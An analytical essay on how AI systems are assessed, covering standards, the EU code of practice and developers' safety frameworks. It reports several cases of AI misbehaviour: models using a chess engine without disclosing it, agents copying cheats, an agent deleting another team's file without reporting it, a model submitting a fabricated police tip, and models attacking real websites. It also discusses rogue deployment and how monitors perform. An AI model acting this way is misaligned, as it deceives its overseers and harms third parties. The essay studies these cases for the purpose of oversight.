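A general-purpose model's behaviour depends on the prompt, the tools it can use and the other agents it works with, even when its weights stay the same. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra was told to play chess to measure "your ability", on a computer that also had a chess engine. The model used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never disclosed the help. Hoang then added a short file defining "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and it used the engine in none of five games. The change is far too large to be chance, but the new rate is uncertain, because a model that used the engine 45 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it in five games in a row.

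Hoang suggests that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them among its abilities. If so, the first 20 games show that the instruction was ambiguous, not necessarily that the model was dishonest. A standard that limits cheating would need to define it, which may be no easier than defining "pedestrian". *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by planting cheats in the tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. That makes the measurement more reliable, but only for the planted cheats.

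Other agents can change behaviour even more than wording does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models (those among the most capable available). Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass the check, and 34 per cent did even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. An assessor who tests one agent at a time could therefore report a low cheating rate to a customer who then gets a high rate when running a team of agents.

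Developers and customers can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The effects can spread beyond the task in those examples. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions Anthropic research, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Assessing each use or assessing the model

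Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) argues against assessing a general model's safety without a use in mind, because the number of possible applications makes the task "intractable". Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf would give each use of a model its own operational design domain, described under five headings: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors would then rate each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity.

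Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes. One hazard is a summary that omits an allergy, and an assessor can estimate how often this happens and how much harm it does. A similar omission from a summary of film reviews would hurt nobody. Once the use is fixed, the hospital's supplier can write requirements, collect representative notes and use the notes to test whether the model meets the requirements, much as Hawkins's team did for stop signs.

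Khlaaf was writing in March 2023, when most people used language models by chatting with them. A coding agent now has one intended use but can take almost any action a computer allows, so specifying that use narrows the hazards much less.

Assessing intended uses also does little to address deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon can try the hospital's summariser, a coding assistant or a stolen copy of the weights. If every customer had to assess this risk, thousands would repeat the same tests, and most would lack the expertise to run them. It makes more sense for the developer to test for the dangerous capability once. The EU's code of practice takes this approach for four categories of risk, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

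Each position seems right about different hazards. The hospital can control what happens to a summary that omits an allergy better than the developer can, while the developer can limit what the model knows about pathogens and filter its answers. But a model's capability does harm only if somebody can reach it, so the developer also has to assess who has access and through which safeguards.

### Frameworks, the EU code and system cards

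Most developers set out their rules for these risks in documents they call safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated capability threshold, such as being able to help someone create biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU have since started requiring frontier developers to create and publish such frameworks, according to Anthropic (2026).

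The EU's version is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It applies to models that the AI Act considers a "systemic risk". Developers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that signs the code must write scenarios showing how each risk could cause harm, then analyse the risk with model evaluations and other information.

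Much of the code concerns the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, under which a developer must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it (an illustration) |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | The head of the team that builds the model |
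| Risk support and monitoring | A risk officer outside that team |
| Risk assurance | An internal auditor |

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report adds a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. An auditor could check most of this without running the model. Knowing who can stop a release is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

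Evidence about the model comes mostly from evaluations and from the system cards or safety reports that developers publish with a release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards and monitoring after launch, then assesses the model against capability levels for weapons and cyberattacks. It also covers independent external testing and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. The developer runs most tests of this kind itself, much as a provider does under the AI Act's internal control procedure, and also wrote the thresholds that the tests address.

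### Outside evaluators and safety cases

To reduce this dependence on the developer, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, partly by comparing benchmark scores, or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption avoids repeating work on nearly identical models, but models with similar scores may still differ in behaviour that the benchmarks do not measure. The models that most need outside testing are unusual ones that few outsiders know how to test, and the second exemption may apply to these most often.

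An external evaluation is narrower than an audit of the company. OpenAI divides the claims that evaluators test into three kinds: whether a model can do something, how well a safeguard withstands attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. These claims are about the artifact, and none of them amounts to a claim that the model is safe. OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for anything that could distort the result, such as a model cheating or refusing to answer.

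METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an audit. In a pilot covering a month in February and March, METR assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's permission. METR measured the agents' abilities and analysed 44 incidents, and found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. The companies' monitors caught more than 80 per cent of attempts in artificial scenarios. Most of this information depends on what happens inside the companies, so an outsider could not get it by querying a finished model.

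Public criteria would help such assessors, because outsiders can't check a model against criteria they can't read. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to release it.

Researchers have also proposed safety cases for AI, for example in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). A safety case needs a stated context, which for a general-purpose model can be one route of access and one type of harm. A developer might claim that the public cannot get meaningful help with a biological weapon through its app. The developer can support this claim by arguing that the model lacks the knowledge or that safeguards block such help.

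The first argument is getting harder to make. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer use those tests to make a strong case that the risk is low. The second argument requires evidence that the safeguards work and are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report in which Anthropic had to correct an earlier one, after finding that contractors' conversations had run without the bioweapon filters. Exposing this required process evidence, because each route to the model had to be checked against a record of which safeguards were active on it, and more thorough tests of the filters would not have shown that they were off.

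### One developer, very different models

A certificate for an organisation helps a buyer choose a model only if the organisation's models are alike in the ways that matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests that a security startup launched in December 2026, allows a rough check. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report it. Gray Swan and Faisal give these results, among others:

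| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The worst result for a Google model is nearly eight times the best. A single ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could have covered the development of both models during its three-year term, so a buyer who relied on it could not have told them apart.

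The comparison does not rule out an effect from Google's procedures. Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models, and smaller models may cheat more for reasons unrelated to management. The two models also come from different generations. If Google changed its training between them and the change reduced cheating, the process improved the product, and a good auditor might have noticed. The tracker cannot separate these explanations. A model may also score low partly because it recognised the test.

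The measurements are also imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. If a standard set a limit of 10 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon's result would probably be too close to the limit to judge, but Gemini 3.8 Flash would clearly fail. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Automated graders can also miss cheating, so the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute treats the rates in its own study of cheating as lower bounds.

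Knowing the developer is still informative. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be unlikely if company practices made no difference. Like a workplace safety certificate, the developer's name can guide a buyer who knows nothing else, but here the buyer can look up the particular model's result.

### A rule that its author can change

A company that sets its own process rules can also remove them. Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

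Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Passing the quick biological tests did not prove that a model was dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and governments had acted slowly on safety. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

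Anthropic's argument was partly about competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's claim that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts appointed by Anthropic must review the report with few or no redactions. When it published the policy, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require this review.

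Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no AI developer's safety promises are worth anything, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to seriously interfere with its business.

The last view is too sweeping if it means the old policy achieved nothing. To comply with that policy, Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated them in May 2025, before it changed the policy. But the critics are right about the commitment to pause. It was meant to bind the company when pausing would hurt its business, and Anthropic withdrew it before that situation arose. The argument about competitors may be correct, but it supports a rule that binds every developer, which no single company can impose.

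The ambiguity would be a problem for regulators too. A rule like "if the model can do this, stop" depends on a measurement that settles whether the model can do it. Without one, developers and officials could still disagree about whether a model had the capability, even if a legislature made the rule compulsory.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account. In an automated test, the model had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

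Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. This is a small example of the problem of the open-ended hazard list, because the staff who wrote the instructions covered the dangers they thought of.

The police system had marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The police learned what it was when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Without the company's records of what its models had done, the incident would probably never have been discovered. But the records did not prevent it, and the notification came 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

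Anthropic had already used stored records to find more serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic dates the earliest incident to April and says that no model deliberately tried to escape. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the misconfiguration, because it was in the test environment.

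After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A process-based standard could require developers to confirm this before they give any agent access to real websites. It could also require them to keep transcripts, search the transcripts on a schedule and notify anyone affected within a fixed number of days. An auditor could check compliance from logs and dates, and could plant a few harmless violations to see how long the company takes to find them.
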